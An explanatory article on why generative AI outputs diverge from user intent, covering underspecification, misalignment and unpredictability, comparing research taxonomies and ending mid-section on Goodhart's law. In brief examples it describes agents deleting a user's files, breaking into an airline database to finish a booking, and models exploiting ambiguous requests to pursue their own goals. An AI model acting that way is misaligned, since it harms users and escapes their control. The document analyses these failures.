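# Why it is hard to tell a generative AI model what you want: underspecification, misalignment and unpredictability

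## Three ways a request and its result can come apart

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, code, images or other material from a prompt, in which a person or a developer describes what the model should make. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text and code. People use them to draft letters, plan trips and build software, but the output often differs from what they meant. Three causes recur in research on the problem. The prompt may leave out something that matters (underspecification). The model may depart from what the person meant even when the prompt makes it clear (misalignment). The person may be unable to predict what a given prompt will produce (unpredictability).

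All three arise from a change in how people operate computers. In older software, a person picks an operation, such as deleting a word or drawing a line. With a generative model, the person describes an outcome and leaves the operations to the machine, as *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) points out. The description therefore has to convey the person's whole intent, meaning everything they want from the output, including wishes they have not stated or not yet formed. Making such a description complete and correct is difficult, and Terry and colleagues call this the "specification problem."

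### From a prompt to an output

A language model does not retrieve a finished answer. It computes, from the prompt, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the output ends. This picking is what Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls sampling. If x is the prompt and y is an output made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole output is a product:

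p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the tokens already picked, so an early choice affects later ones. Suppose a requested program has a 60% chance of starting in JavaScript and a 40% chance of starting in Python. Two people who type the same words can then receive programs that have almost no lines in common. Many image models instead turn random noise into a picture step by step, but the prompt still only makes some outputs more likely than others, and the user receives one sample.

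A setting called temperature controls how random the output is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt can produce different answers. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, traces this variation to rounding combined with the way providers group requests. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit. Providers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the last digit can decide between them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same effect in SGLang, a program for running language models, where a user who resubmits an identical prompt may get a different answer because other people's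 requests shared the batch. Engineers can remove this source of variation, but the simplest method, switching off flexible batching, severely cuts the number of requests a machine can serve.

### Why incomplete requests usually work between people

People often leave things out of requests, and nobody could list every unwanted result in advance. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives the example of asking a friend for coffee. The friend does not bring a bag of raw beans or snatch a cup from a stranger, although the request excluded neither.

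Winograd and Flores's *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), a critique of the artificial intelligence of its day, contains the standard illustration. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. The person looks, finds none and asks where it is. The answer is "In the cells of the eggplant." This is true but useless, because the person wanted a drink. For Winograd and Flores, an appropriate answer has to suit the questioner's background and purpose, and the eggplant might be the right thing to mention if the purpose were different. David Chapman's *purpose of meaning*, an essay on the website Meaningness, sets the same conversation in a biochemistry laboratory, where someone wants to store a chemical that traces of moisture would spoil. Even McCarthy (1986), a founder of AI research who defended the field against the book, said he especially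 liked the refrigerator question and granted that some of the book's examples caused trouble for the formal methods then in use.

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that listeners usually understand what speakers mean because they treat talk as cooperative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Grice, his Cooperative Principle holds that each speaker contributes what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. Under its more specific maxims, speakers should give enough information and no more (Quantity), try to speak the truth (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). A listener who assumes that the speaker follows these maxims can work out what the words leave unsaid. "Could you close the door?" has the form of a question about ability, but the hearer responds by closing the door. If a driver says the car is low on gas and a passer-by mentions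 a station around the corner, the driver infers that the station is open, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. The passer-by can cancel that inference by adding that the station may be shut.

Under the Quantity maxim, a cooperative speaker leaves out whatever the listener can supply, so short and incomplete prompts come from good conversational habits rather than carelessness. Huang's (2025) master's thesis on underspecified questions, *Who won the last elections?*, treats underspecification between people as a feature of efficient communication. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment that shows how strong this habit is. Annotators were given complete instructions and asked to reproduce them through a chat window, but they conveyed the whole instruction only 34% of the time.

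The listener can supply the missing part only from something that both sides have. Linguists call this common ground, an expression that Stalnaker (2002) traces back to Grice's lectures. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as everything that the members of a group take themselves to share, including what they know, believe, perceive and assume. The sharing has to be mutual. If Ken and Maggy are to meet at the British Museum at noon, each must expect to be there and also believe that they both have this expectation. Clark distinguishes communal common ground, which people have by belonging to the same group (two pediatricians can presume a good deal about each other), from personal common ground, which comes from experiences they have had together and which a request like "The usual, please" depends on.

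Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, conclude that people minimise their combined effort in conversation and stop once they have understood each other well enough "for current purposes". In one recorded exchange they discuss, a man stumbles through a question about whether a woman and her husband have a car. She checks ("have a car?"), he confirms, and then she answers. Composing a flawless question would have taken more effort than a rough attempt and a quick check. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* similarly argues that a speaker can use a shorter, ambiguous expression because the listener takes on part of the work.

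The arrangement depends on corrections taking little effort. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) recorded informal conversation in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours, listeners signalled trouble and invited a fix 2,053 times, about once every 1.4 minutes. Some just said "Huh?", some asked about one part of the message ("Who?"), and others offered a guess for confirmation ("she had a boy?"). They tended to choose the most specific form they could, which leaves the original speaker the least to do. A model's clarifying questions, which it asks to obtain a missing requirement before committing to an answer, can vary in the same way, from "please say more" to "should this run in a browser?"

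People write prompts much as they would talk to another person, but without some of the common ground that makes this safe in conversation. Clark argues that chatbots, having no biography, can establish little personal common ground, and that they belong to no community, such as engineers or Lutherans, whose knowledge a user could take for granted. The argument about communities now looks weaker than the one about biography. Clark's example is a nuclear physicist who wonders whether a chatbot can discuss leptons, and current models plainly can. But a model that can discuss particle physics may still have no information about this physicist's half-finished paper. Uploaded files and memory of earlier chats help, but they contain only what somebody has put there.

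Huang gives an example of this problem. Asked "When did we become a unified country?", Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model Meta released in 2024, answered for the United States without establishing who "we" were. One reply from an older model isn't evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is clear enough. The question doesn't name a country, and an Italian asking another Italian wouldn't need to name one.

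People may also be less likely to correct a misunderstanding when they are dealing with an AI. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, argues that misunderstanding between people has always been common but survivable because they catch it quickly. The paper cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people were less likely to start repairing a misunderstanding when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. That study predates today's chatbots, so the size of the effect may be different now. Abbaschian's own worry is that an AI can choose between readings of a request without anyone noticing. In an invented scenario, a head of state asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to the defence ministry, without saying whether it should call for preparations or give an order to proceed. The assistant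 writes for the more consequential reading, and nothing in the letter shows that the request was ambiguous.

### The three terms defined

A little notation helps to keep the causes apart. Let A be the set of outputs that the user would accept. Let S(x) be the set of outputs that fit the words of the prompt x. And let p(y|x), as before, be the probability that the model gives to an output y. The chance of a satisfactory result is then the total probability that falls inside A:

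P(accept) = the sum of p(y|x) over all y in A

The symbols are only an aid, since no user could write A out in full, and A may change when the user sees a draft and realizes they want something new. Requirements are usually easier to think about. Each requirement is one checkable condition that an output must meet to satisfy the intent.

A request is underspecified when S(x) includes outputs outside A because the prompt omits a requirement that matters. Those outputs fit the words but would still disappoint the user. Almost any prompt is underspecified if read literally, as the eggplant shows. The troublesome cases are those where a sensible reader who knew the circumstances would still be unsure. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) includes the circumstances in its definition. It deals with agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps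 towards a goal without instructions for each one. It counts a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together fail to determine a unique intended sequence of actions. By this definition, "Run the tests" is complete if a project has one set of tests, but not if it has three. Requiring a unique sequence is stricter than most users would be, since someone who would be happy with any of six programs doesn't need the prompt to single one out.

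When a prompt omits a requirement, the model fills the gap with its default behavior. If that default happens to suit the user, the output gives no sign that the requirement was missing.

Misalignment, in the narrow sense that applies to a single prompt, means that p puts weight on outputs that a sensible reading of the prompt rules out. Some of these lie outside S(x), such as a 300-word answer to a request for 100 words. Others fit the prompt's wording but go against its obvious meaning, like the water in the eggplant. The standard is what a reasonable person would take the request to mean. Schneier and Raghavan propose the same standard for measuring agents and accept that applying it takes human judgment. They also note that misunderstanding increases with differences in age, culture and background. Where reasonable readers disagree about what a prompt settles, they will also disagree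 about whether a bad output shows misalignment or underspecification, and no notation can remove this disagreement.

Schneier and Raghavan describe two forms of what they call genie behaviour. An agent may satisfy a strange reading of the request, such as buying a coffee plantation when the user wanted a cup of coffee. Or it may reach the right result by unacceptable means, such as booking a sold-out flight by breaking into the airline's database. They exclude ordinary blunders, such as fetching second-quarter figures instead of third-quarter ones. The definition in terms of p includes blunders because it depends only on the result, not on its cause.

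In much of the literature on AI safety, "alignment" has a wider sense. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, call a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human actor intends, and for simplicity they take that actor to be the developer. On their definition, an aligned model can still fail because it lacks the ability to succeed. It can also refuse a user's request if the developer wants it to.

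Unpredictability means that the user cannot foresee a draw from p, or how p will shift when the prompt or the model changes. Outputs vary between runs because of sampling, and they also vary with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. According to *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), different phrasings of the same need produce widely divergent outputs, and a prompt tuned for one model frequently does worse on another. Unpredictability also depends on the user's experience. Buttons and menus show what ordinary software can do, but a blank text box, as Terry and colleagues observe, gives few signs of where a model's abilities end. A newcomer may therefore be surprised by an output that the model would produce every time and that a practised user would expect. Unpredictability is harmless when all the probability lies inside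 A, because the user will like any output the model produces.

How much these problems matter depends on how often the prompt runs. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) distinguishes people who write a prompt for one occasion, and need only one satisfactory response, from developers whose prompt has to work across many situations. Suppose P(accept) is 0.9 and the runs are independent. A person willing to try twice has a 99% chance of getting at least one good output, while a developer whose product runs the same prompt 1,000 times a day should expect about 100 bad ones.

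### One request, eighty-one programs

"Write me a TODO app" is an example from Terry and colleagues, who call it under-specified because it does not mention the programming language, the platform, the features and so on. To put numbers on it, suppose that four choices are open and each has three options:

- the language is JavaScript, Python or Java;
- the app runs in a browser, on a phone or as a desktop program;
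- it offers a bare list, a list with due dates, or due dates and reminders;
- it stores the list on the user's device, in an online account, or nowhere, so that the list vanishes when the app closes.

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 programs in S(x). A user who does not care about the language, wants the app in a browser, needs due dates with or without reminders, and wants the list to stay on the device would accept 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 6 of them. If the model were equally likely to produce any of the 81, the chance of success would be 6/81, or about 7%.

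Adding "in the browser" cuts the 81 programs to 27 and raises the chance of getting an acceptable one to 22%. Adding "keep the list on my device" leaves 9 programs and raises the chance to 67%. Adding "include due dates" leaves only the 6 acceptable programs, and the user never had to mention the language. A prompt can therefore leave many choices open without being underspecified in any way that matters, as long as the user doesn't care how those choices are made.

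Real models favor some outputs over others. Suppose one nearly always writes a bare browser list in JavaScript. For this user, the result is a failure of underspecification, because the app matches the request but lacks the due dates, which the user wanted but didn't ask for. Terry and colleagues imagine an assistant that first states what it is about to build, in their example an app in JavaScript and HTML where people can add and delete items. A user who read that description could object before the assistant wrote any code.

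Misalignment occurs when the user explicitly asks for due dates and the app has none. It also occurs when the app has everything the user asked for, but an agent deleted the user's other files to make room while setting it up. The prompt did not forbid that, but no reasonable reader would take a request for a TODO app as permission to do it.

Unpredictability is the problem if the original five-word prompt produces an app with due dates on Monday and a bare list on Tuesday, or if changing "TODO app" to "to-do list app" produces a desktop program instead of a browser page. A user who liked Monday's app cannot know what the same prompt will produce on Tuesday.

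Two questions sort most cases. Did the request settle the point? Would the same prompt do it again? The answers are independent of each other, so they give four combinations:

| | The same prompt does it every time | The same prompt does it only sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| The request left the point open | No mention of due dates, and every app lacks them: underspecification with a steady default | No mention of due dates, and some apps have them: underspecification and unpredictability |
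| The request settled the point | The prompt asks for due dates, and every app lacks them: misalignment | The prompt asks for due dates, and one app in ten lacks them: misalignment and unpredictability |

Running the prompt again tests only for variation between runs. The user has to change the wording or the model version to learn whether either affects the result.

The questions apply to one requirement at a time, and a single output can fail on several. Suppose the prompt is "Write me a TODO app for the browser, with due dates", and the result is a browser app that has no due dates and saves the list to an online account. The missing dates are a case of misalignment, and the online account is a case of underspecification. If five more runs all use the online account but four of them include due dates, the missing dates are also hard to predict, unlike the online account. Running the same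 prompt again will probably produce an app with due dates, but it will still use the online account. Adding a sentence about storage to the prompt may well fix that, but some runs could still omit the due dates.

One cause can also lead to another. An omission lets p spread out more, which makes the next draw harder to predict. It can also lead to misalignment, at least as *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* uses the word, when the agent guesses wrong about the missing part and acts on that guess. In the narrow sense, a wrong guess that any sensible person might have made is still a case of underspecification. But sometimes a sensible person would ask instead of guessing. Someone told to "clear out the old lists", with no hint of which lists are old, would check before deleting anything, and an agent that deletes them without asking does something the request,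 sensibly read, doesn't allow.

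## How researchers have divided the problem

The grouping into underspecification, misalignment and unpredictability draws on human-computer interaction, language research, software engineering and AI safety, but none of the main published schemes uses it. Each field divides the problem according to what its own members can do about it. Interface designers look at what a person has to do at each step, software engineers look for faults in the prompt, and safety researchers ask whose goals a system serves. As a result, some schemes leave out failures that are central to others, and the same word can mean quite different things.

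### Norman's two gulfs

Much of the interface work starts from two gaps between a person and a machine that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described in the 1980s. The gulf of execution is the distance between what the person wants and the input the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the machine displays and what the person needs to know to judge the result. For example, someone who wants to control how fast a tank fills, but has a gauge that shows only the current level, must work out the rate by watching it change. Displaying the rate would close most of the gulf of evaluation.

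Norman also broke an interaction into seven stages, from setting a goal, through forming an intention and acting on it, to comparing the outcome with the goal. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) write in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* that interface research mostly took the forming of intentions for granted. The designer of a word processor, for example, doesn't need to know why somebody wants a phrase in bold.

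Prompting narrows the gulf of execution because the user no longer has to find the right menu. But Subramonyam and colleagues expect the gulf of evaluation to widen, because output from a probabilistic process is harder to interpret. Underspecification belongs mainly to the gulf of execution, since the user hasn't turned the whole intent into input. Unpredictability makes both gulfs harder to cross, because a user who can't foresee the output has trouble choosing words and then has trouble telling whether a poor result came from the wording or from chance.

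Misalignment doesn't fit naturally into the gulfs. They are defined by the effort the user has to make, on the assumption that the machine will carry out a correct command, which was safe for something like a Bold button.

### The gulf of envisioning

Subramonyam and colleagues add a third gulf, between a person's first intention and a prompt that anticipates how a model could produce something good. Their example is "Write a toast for Taylor". In a fuller request, the user would explain that Taylor is their best friend and is retiring, and ask for a toast of about five minutes with some humour and a word about golf. To write this, the user has to plan the toast almost as if composing it. That takes effort, so many people just state the goal.

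Three gaps make up this gulf. The capability gap is the user's inability to say how the task should be done. Cutting two pages to one involves many choices about what to keep, and a person who normally makes those choices while writing may never have put them into words. The instruction gap comes next, when the user has a plan but cannot find the wording that gets the model to carry it out, partly because slight changes in wording can lead to significantly different outputs. The intentionality gap appears once the model has produced the text. Because the user skipped the planning, they have nothing to compare the text with, and may accept it or keep to the first draft and adjust only its details.

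The paper's definitions vary somewhat. In the introduction, the capability gap concerns setting goals that the model can accomplish, and the intentionality gap concerns what output to expect, which is close to unpredictability. Later, the intentionality gap is about wishes that the user hasn't formed. The abstract calls all three gaps "misalignments", although none of them involves a model that departs from a clear request.

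The same paper places interfaces along three dimensions. Intent specificity is how precisely the user states what they want, functional flexibility is the range of tasks the system can perform, and output determinacy is how far the input determines the output. A calculator has a few set functions and gives one answer to each calculation. ChatGPT accepts vague or precise requests for almost any task and can answer the same request in many ways. Unlike a booking form that requires a date, a chat window accepts requests with details missing, so low specificity can go unnoticed. Unpredictability falls under output determinacy, and also under functional flexibility when the user doesn't know what the system can do.

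Maneesh Agrawala, who co-wrote the paper, has argued separately that a tool makes a poor interface when users cannot form a conceptual model that lets them predict what it will do. A conceptual model is a simple picture of how a system works, such as the "clipboard" that holds copied text. Such a picture lets a writer imagine how a long heading will look and shorten it before typing. Subramonyam and colleagues think users fall back on trial and error because they lack adequate pictures of language models.

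Human assistants would also fail Agrawala's standard if it were applied strictly, since nobody can predict a colleague's draft word for word. But people learn whether a colleague's drafts are usually acceptable, and on which subjects. The argument is strongest when the output varies in ways that matter to the user.

### What, how and whether it worked

Terry and colleagues keep Norman's cycle but divide it by what the person and the model need to agree on. Specification alignment concerns what the model should make, and process alignment concerns how the model makes it, for instance which code libraries it uses. Evaluation alignment means helping the user verify and understand the result, perhaps by running the code in a sandbox, an isolated space where it can't do damage.

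Specification alignment corresponds roughly to Norman's gulf of execution, and evaluation alignment to the gulf of evaluation. Process alignment spans both, because a user may want to control the steps beforehand and inspect them afterwards. It also covers a failure that the earlier schemes leave out, in which the result is right but the means are unacceptable. For example, an agent might delete files to make room for a TODO app.

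Terry and colleagues separate interpreting a request from carrying it out. An image model that makes photorealistic pictures but leaves out details the user asked for has low specification alignment. A model that includes every detail but draws badly doesn't have this problem, because it interpreted the request correctly and only executed it poorly. Both failures count as misalignment in the narrow sense if any sensible reader would assume the request included good drawing. The distinction is still useful because confirming the request might fix the first picture but would do little for the second.

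Unpredictability comes up under more than one type of alignment. Specification alignment includes teaching the user what the model can do. Process alignment includes settings such as "chaos" in the image generator Midjourney. This setting affects how much the pictures differ from each other, but the interface doesn't help users predict what a particular value will do.

Good design could close Norman's gulfs, but Terry and colleagues suspect that nobody can fully close the gulfs they describe for sufficiently advanced systems. A very general model may have too many uses for anyone to describe to the user, and it may produce output that the user isn't able to check.

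### Longer lists

Riche, Offenwanger and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Instruments*, name five challenges for users. People can find it hard to put something, such as a visual style, into words (intent formulation), to give enough detail (intent disambiguation), and to decide what they want or find out what is possible (intent resolution). The other two challenges are steering, which means working from a first result towards a better one, and workflow, which is difficult because chat forces them to explore ideas in a single sequence.

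This list separates several reasons a prompt might leave out the same detail. A user who asks for a picture of a bird may not specify a style because they forgot to, have no word for it or haven't chosen one. Asking "which style?" would help the user who forgot, but users with the other two reasons probably need to see examples. Randomness appears only under steering, where a user who dislikes a result can run the same prompt again or edit it.

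*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) sorts twelve challenges by the direction in which information must travel. Three concern what the user must convey to the agent, five concern what the agent must convey to the user, and four, including consistent behaviour, apply to all communication. Sorting by direction groups some different kinds of problem together. For example, the challenge of conveying the user's goals covers both a request for papers by "Peter Clark", a name that many researchers may share, and a hypothetical business trip. For the trip, the user gives the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times, and the agent books scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting. The request for papers lacks information, whereas the meeting times alone should have ruled out the resort.

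Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, treat prompts as software and their faults as bugs. Their six dimensions are:

- specification and intent;
- input and content;
- structure and formatting;
- context and memory;
- performance and efficiency;
- maintainability and engineering.

The first dimension includes underspecified constraints ("Generate test cases."), intent misalignment, and ambiguous and conflicting instructions. Intent misalignment here means that the prompt doesn't reflect what the user wanted, so a model could follow the prompt perfectly and still not give the user what they wanted. In this scheme, unpredictability is an effect of conflicting instructions, not a defect, and the randomness of models is a condition under which all prompts run.

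Tian and colleagues aimed for categories that don't overlap, but they spread omissions across three of their six dimensions. Missing success criteria are a specification defect, a missing output format is a formatting defect, and missing background is a context defect. This division may suit an engineer who repairs prompts part by part, but it is less useful for studying misalignment. If a prompt asks for tests written with pytest and the model later switches to another tool, unittest, the taxonomy lists this as a defect of context and memory, even though the user asked clearly.

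The study of multi-turn conversation that reported the 34% figure treats misalignment as a cause of underspecification. Its appendix lists three root causes: intent misalignment, where the AI fails to understand the user's intent or motivation; incomplete descriptions of the task; and, in settings such as the game Minecraft, unclear references to places and objects. Including misalignment makes sense if underspecification means that the model has understood too little, whatever the prompt contained, since a model's misunderstanding cannot make an earlier prompt incomplete.

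*Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* comes closest to the division used here, since it also has three parts. It describes the gap between what users need and what AI systems receive as "intent transmission loss". Two forms of this loss, differences between phrasings and differences between models, belong under unpredictability. The third is the trouble non-experts have writing precise prompts for fields such as medicine and law, which leads to underspecification. The paper has no separate category for misalignment, where the model receives the intent intact but departs from it.

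In *Beyond the prompt*, Benhammou (2025) analyses misalignment by distinguishing the goals of a system's designers from those of its users. Benhammou then divides the user's role into intent, accountability and influence on the model, for example through the feedback that companies use in training.

The table shows where the three problems fall in each scheme. The placements are interpretations, because most of these schemes predate the three-part grouping or do not use it.

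| Scheme | What it sorts | Underspecification | Misalignment | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norman's gulfs | The user's effort before and after the machine acts | Gulf of execution | No clear place | Widens both gulfs |
| Subramonyam and colleagues | What the user has yet to work out | Capability and instruction gaps | No clear place, though the word covers all three gaps | Instruction gap; output determinacy |
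| Terry and colleagues | What user and model must agree on | Specification alignment | Specification or process alignment | Split between specification and process |
| Riche and colleagues | The user's difficulties | Formulation, disambiguation and resolution | No clear place; the user corrects it by steering | Steering |
| Bansal and colleagues | The direction in which information travels | User to agent | Mostly user to agent | Consistency, a general challenge |
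| Tian and colleagues | Defects in prompts | Three of six dimensions | The term means a prompt that misstates the intent | An effect of conflicting instructions |
| *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* | Ways of losing intent | Difficulty for non-experts | No clear place | Differences between phrasings and models |
| Benhammou | Whose goals count, and how users behave | No clear place | The main subject, seen by designers and by users | No clear place |

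Misalignment gets the least attention in the interface schemes. These schemes are meant to help designers help users, and a designer can add a form field or a preview more easily than retrain a model.

### One word, several meanings

"Underspecification" has a second meaning in machine learning. D'Amour and co-authors used the term in 2020 for their finding that one training procedure can yield several models that score equally well on held-out test data but behave differently in use. Anwar and colleagues cite that work while discussing incomplete goals in natural language, so both senses appear in the same passage. In both, the stated criterion allows several candidates. An incomplete prompt allows several outputs, and a longer prompt reduces their number, but it doesn't reduce the number of models a training procedure can yield. This second kind of underspecification may still affect users,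 because two versions of a model that score the same on every test could fill the same gap in a prompt differently.

The term "misalignment" raises the question of what a model should align with. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Terry and colleagues quote, lists "instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values". These can conflict in a single request. A student who asks for a finished essay has given an instruction, but the intention may be to pass a course, and the student's interest may lie in learning to write. A model that produces the essay satisfies the instruction and the intention, but perhaps not the interest.

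Benhammou cites an argument by LaCroix and Bengio that an AI can match its creators' intent perfectly and still be misaligned with the welfare of its users. Benhammou's account also covers people who use AI to spread disinformation on purpose. A model that writes the false story they request is aligned in the narrow sense, so alignment in that sense has little to do with whether an output is good for anyone else. "Misalignment" has another meaning in *Drift-Bench++*, the benchmark in *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), where it refers to faults in the communication between a user and an agent.

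"Unpredictability" refers to at least three things. A model can produce different outputs from the same input, which *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) calls "generative variability". Its output can also change with the wording of the prompt, which is part of the instruction gap. Finally, a model can have abilities that its developers did not expect.

The older reference on surprising abilities is *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). As developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a model's average prediction error falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter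 version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.

A jump like that surprises whoever trains the next model. People using a finished model face a different version of the problem, where nobody knows about an ability until the right input reveals it. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, ended up letting players discuss any topic. Repeating one prompt a thousand times would measure generative variability very well but could miss such an ability completely.

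### Whether the three can be separated

If an output is disappointing because the prompt left something out, adding the missing information should fix it. If it doesn't, the problem has another cause.

*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) contains a test of this kind. It scores answers to ambiguous questions by a lenient standard, which accepts a correct answer to any valid reading, and a strict one, which accepts only a correct answer to the reading the user meant. It also tries a "disambiguation oracle", which gives the model the intended reading. Suppose that half the people who ask a question mean reading 1, half mean reading 2, and the model always answers reading 1 correctly. The model scores 100% by the lenient standard and 50% by the strict one. With the oracle, its strict score rises to 100% if it also knows the answer to reading 2, and stays at 50% if it doesn't.

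Both patterns appeared in the experiment to some degree. The oracle helped Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model from 2025, much more than Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the same year. The paper concludes that some models lacked the facts they needed to use the clarification. So a wrong answer can result from both an unclear request and missing knowledge, and the missing knowledge may not become apparent until someone clarifies the request.

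The case is harder when the model could have noticed the gap. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, yet rarely ask for clarification by default. The paper attributes this to training that rewards accurate answers and gives no credit for expressing doubt or asking. A wrong guess still counts as misalignment only if a sensible person would have asked, but the model's ability to recognise ambiguity makes its failure to ask harder to excuse when a mistake would be serious.

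Ambiguity can also hide misalignment. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) cites work by Choi and co-authors in which models exploited ambiguities to pursue goals other than the user's, for instance by misreading words of quantity or the grouping of terms in a logical statement. Because the output still fits the prompt's wording, nobody could tell from one example whether the model had exploited the ambiguity or simply guessed wrong. An experimenter would have to change the competing goal and see whether the model's reading of the request changed with it.

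Some work defines underspecification in a way that overlaps with unpredictability. *What Prompts Don't Say* defines a prompt as underspecified when it omits essential requirements so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". A prompt can meet this definition even if the model always responds to it in the same way. But the paper adds that developers may want consistency even on points they don't want to specify. A shop may not care whether its assistant greets customers with "Hi" or "Hello", but still want it to stick to one. Since either greeting is acceptable, only unpredictable switching between them would violate the shop's requirement.

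Users can also misread an agent's behavior. Bansal and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that buys an expensive part because the cheaper one wouldn't fit. To a user who doesn't know this, the agent seems to have ignored an obvious preference for saving money. The agent in their example has also failed to consider the user's budget, so an explanation would resolve only one of the two complaints.

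Users' own accounts of their difficulties are similarly mixed. In *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), 12.8% of respondents gave a substantive answer to an optional question about difficulties. The researchers coded 40.0% of these comments as problems of "prompt–intent alignment" and 23.3% as problems in formulating prompts. Some comments received more than one code, so the five most common themes add up to 113%. The figures come from a small, self-selected group. The researchers also use "alignment" in a different sense, to mean students' trouble in turning goals into instructions, which is closer to underspecification.

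All of these tests assume that the user wanted something definite. But a third draft may lead someone to decide that the toast should be serious, a requirement they hadn't formed when they wrote the prompt. *Beyond Oracle Communication* drops the assumption and lets the simulated user's intent change during the interaction, so a request that was complete at the start can become incomplete later. It also combines several communication faults in one request. Adding faults didn't lower every score, but it widened the gap between agents that recovered the missing intent by interacting and agents that had to resolve the uncertainties alone.

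## Theory: when a prompt behaves like a Goodhart proxy

A prompt resembles a proxy, a stated or measured target that stands in for the real goal, because the user cannot write out their intent in full. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave this weakness of proxies its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

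*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example from Hanoi in 1902. French officials wanted fewer rats and ended up paying residents for each rat tail they delivered. Tails had been a reasonable sign of dead rats until the officials started paying for them. Residents then delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats were soon running around the city, and some residents bred rats for the bounty.

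If prompts fail in the same way, a model that works harder to satisfy the words of a request will eventually serve the user worse. Whether this happens depends on how the proxy fails and on optimisation pressure, or how hard a process searches for outputs that score well on the proxy.

### Four ways a proxy fails

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures that Goodhart's law covers into four mechanisms, all of which can affect a prompt.

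Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors in the score. If a user asks for 20 slogans and has a second model rate them, the top-rated slogan is probably good, but the second model probably also overrated it. The user should therefore expect it to be somewhat worse than its rating. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

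In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Shorter emails are often clearer, so a user might ask a model to make an email "as short as possible". Cutting it from 300 words to 100 removes padding, but cutting it further to 5 removes the information.

Causal Goodhart occurs when somebody acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. A user who has noticed that well-researched reports contain many references might ask for "at least 30 references". The references are a result of research, so adding more of them doesn't make a report better researched. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

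Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals. "Book the hotel with the best reviews" is a sensible instruction until hotel owners learn that AI agents choose this way and start buying reviews. The other party can also be whoever receives the reward, like the people in Hanoi who bred rats to collect a bounty on them.

The slogans and the email go wrong through selection, so more searching does more harm. The padded references, however, result from the user's poor choice of target, so a model can add them in a single answer without comparing alternatives.

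### Why an imperfect score usually still helps

Let G be how good an output really is for the user, and let M be its score on the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score as

M = G + e

where e is the error (they use the Greek letter ξ). A positive error means that the output scores better than it deserves.

Suppose G and e are independent and normally distributed around zero, with the same variance. If an output scores m, then G and e add up to m. Because the two are statistically interchangeable, each is m/2 on average. An output that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1. The user should still pick the output that scores 4, although on average half of its apparent advantage is error.

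When the variances differ, the expected quality is m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)). For example, if the error has three times the variance of the quality, the expected quality is m/4. Selection helps less as the error variance grows, but it never lowers the expected quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also look at the correlation between score and quality among only the top-scoring outputs. In the normal case, it falls towards zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. So the score gets worse at ranking the top outputs, even though their average quality keeps rising.

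### When harder selection does harm

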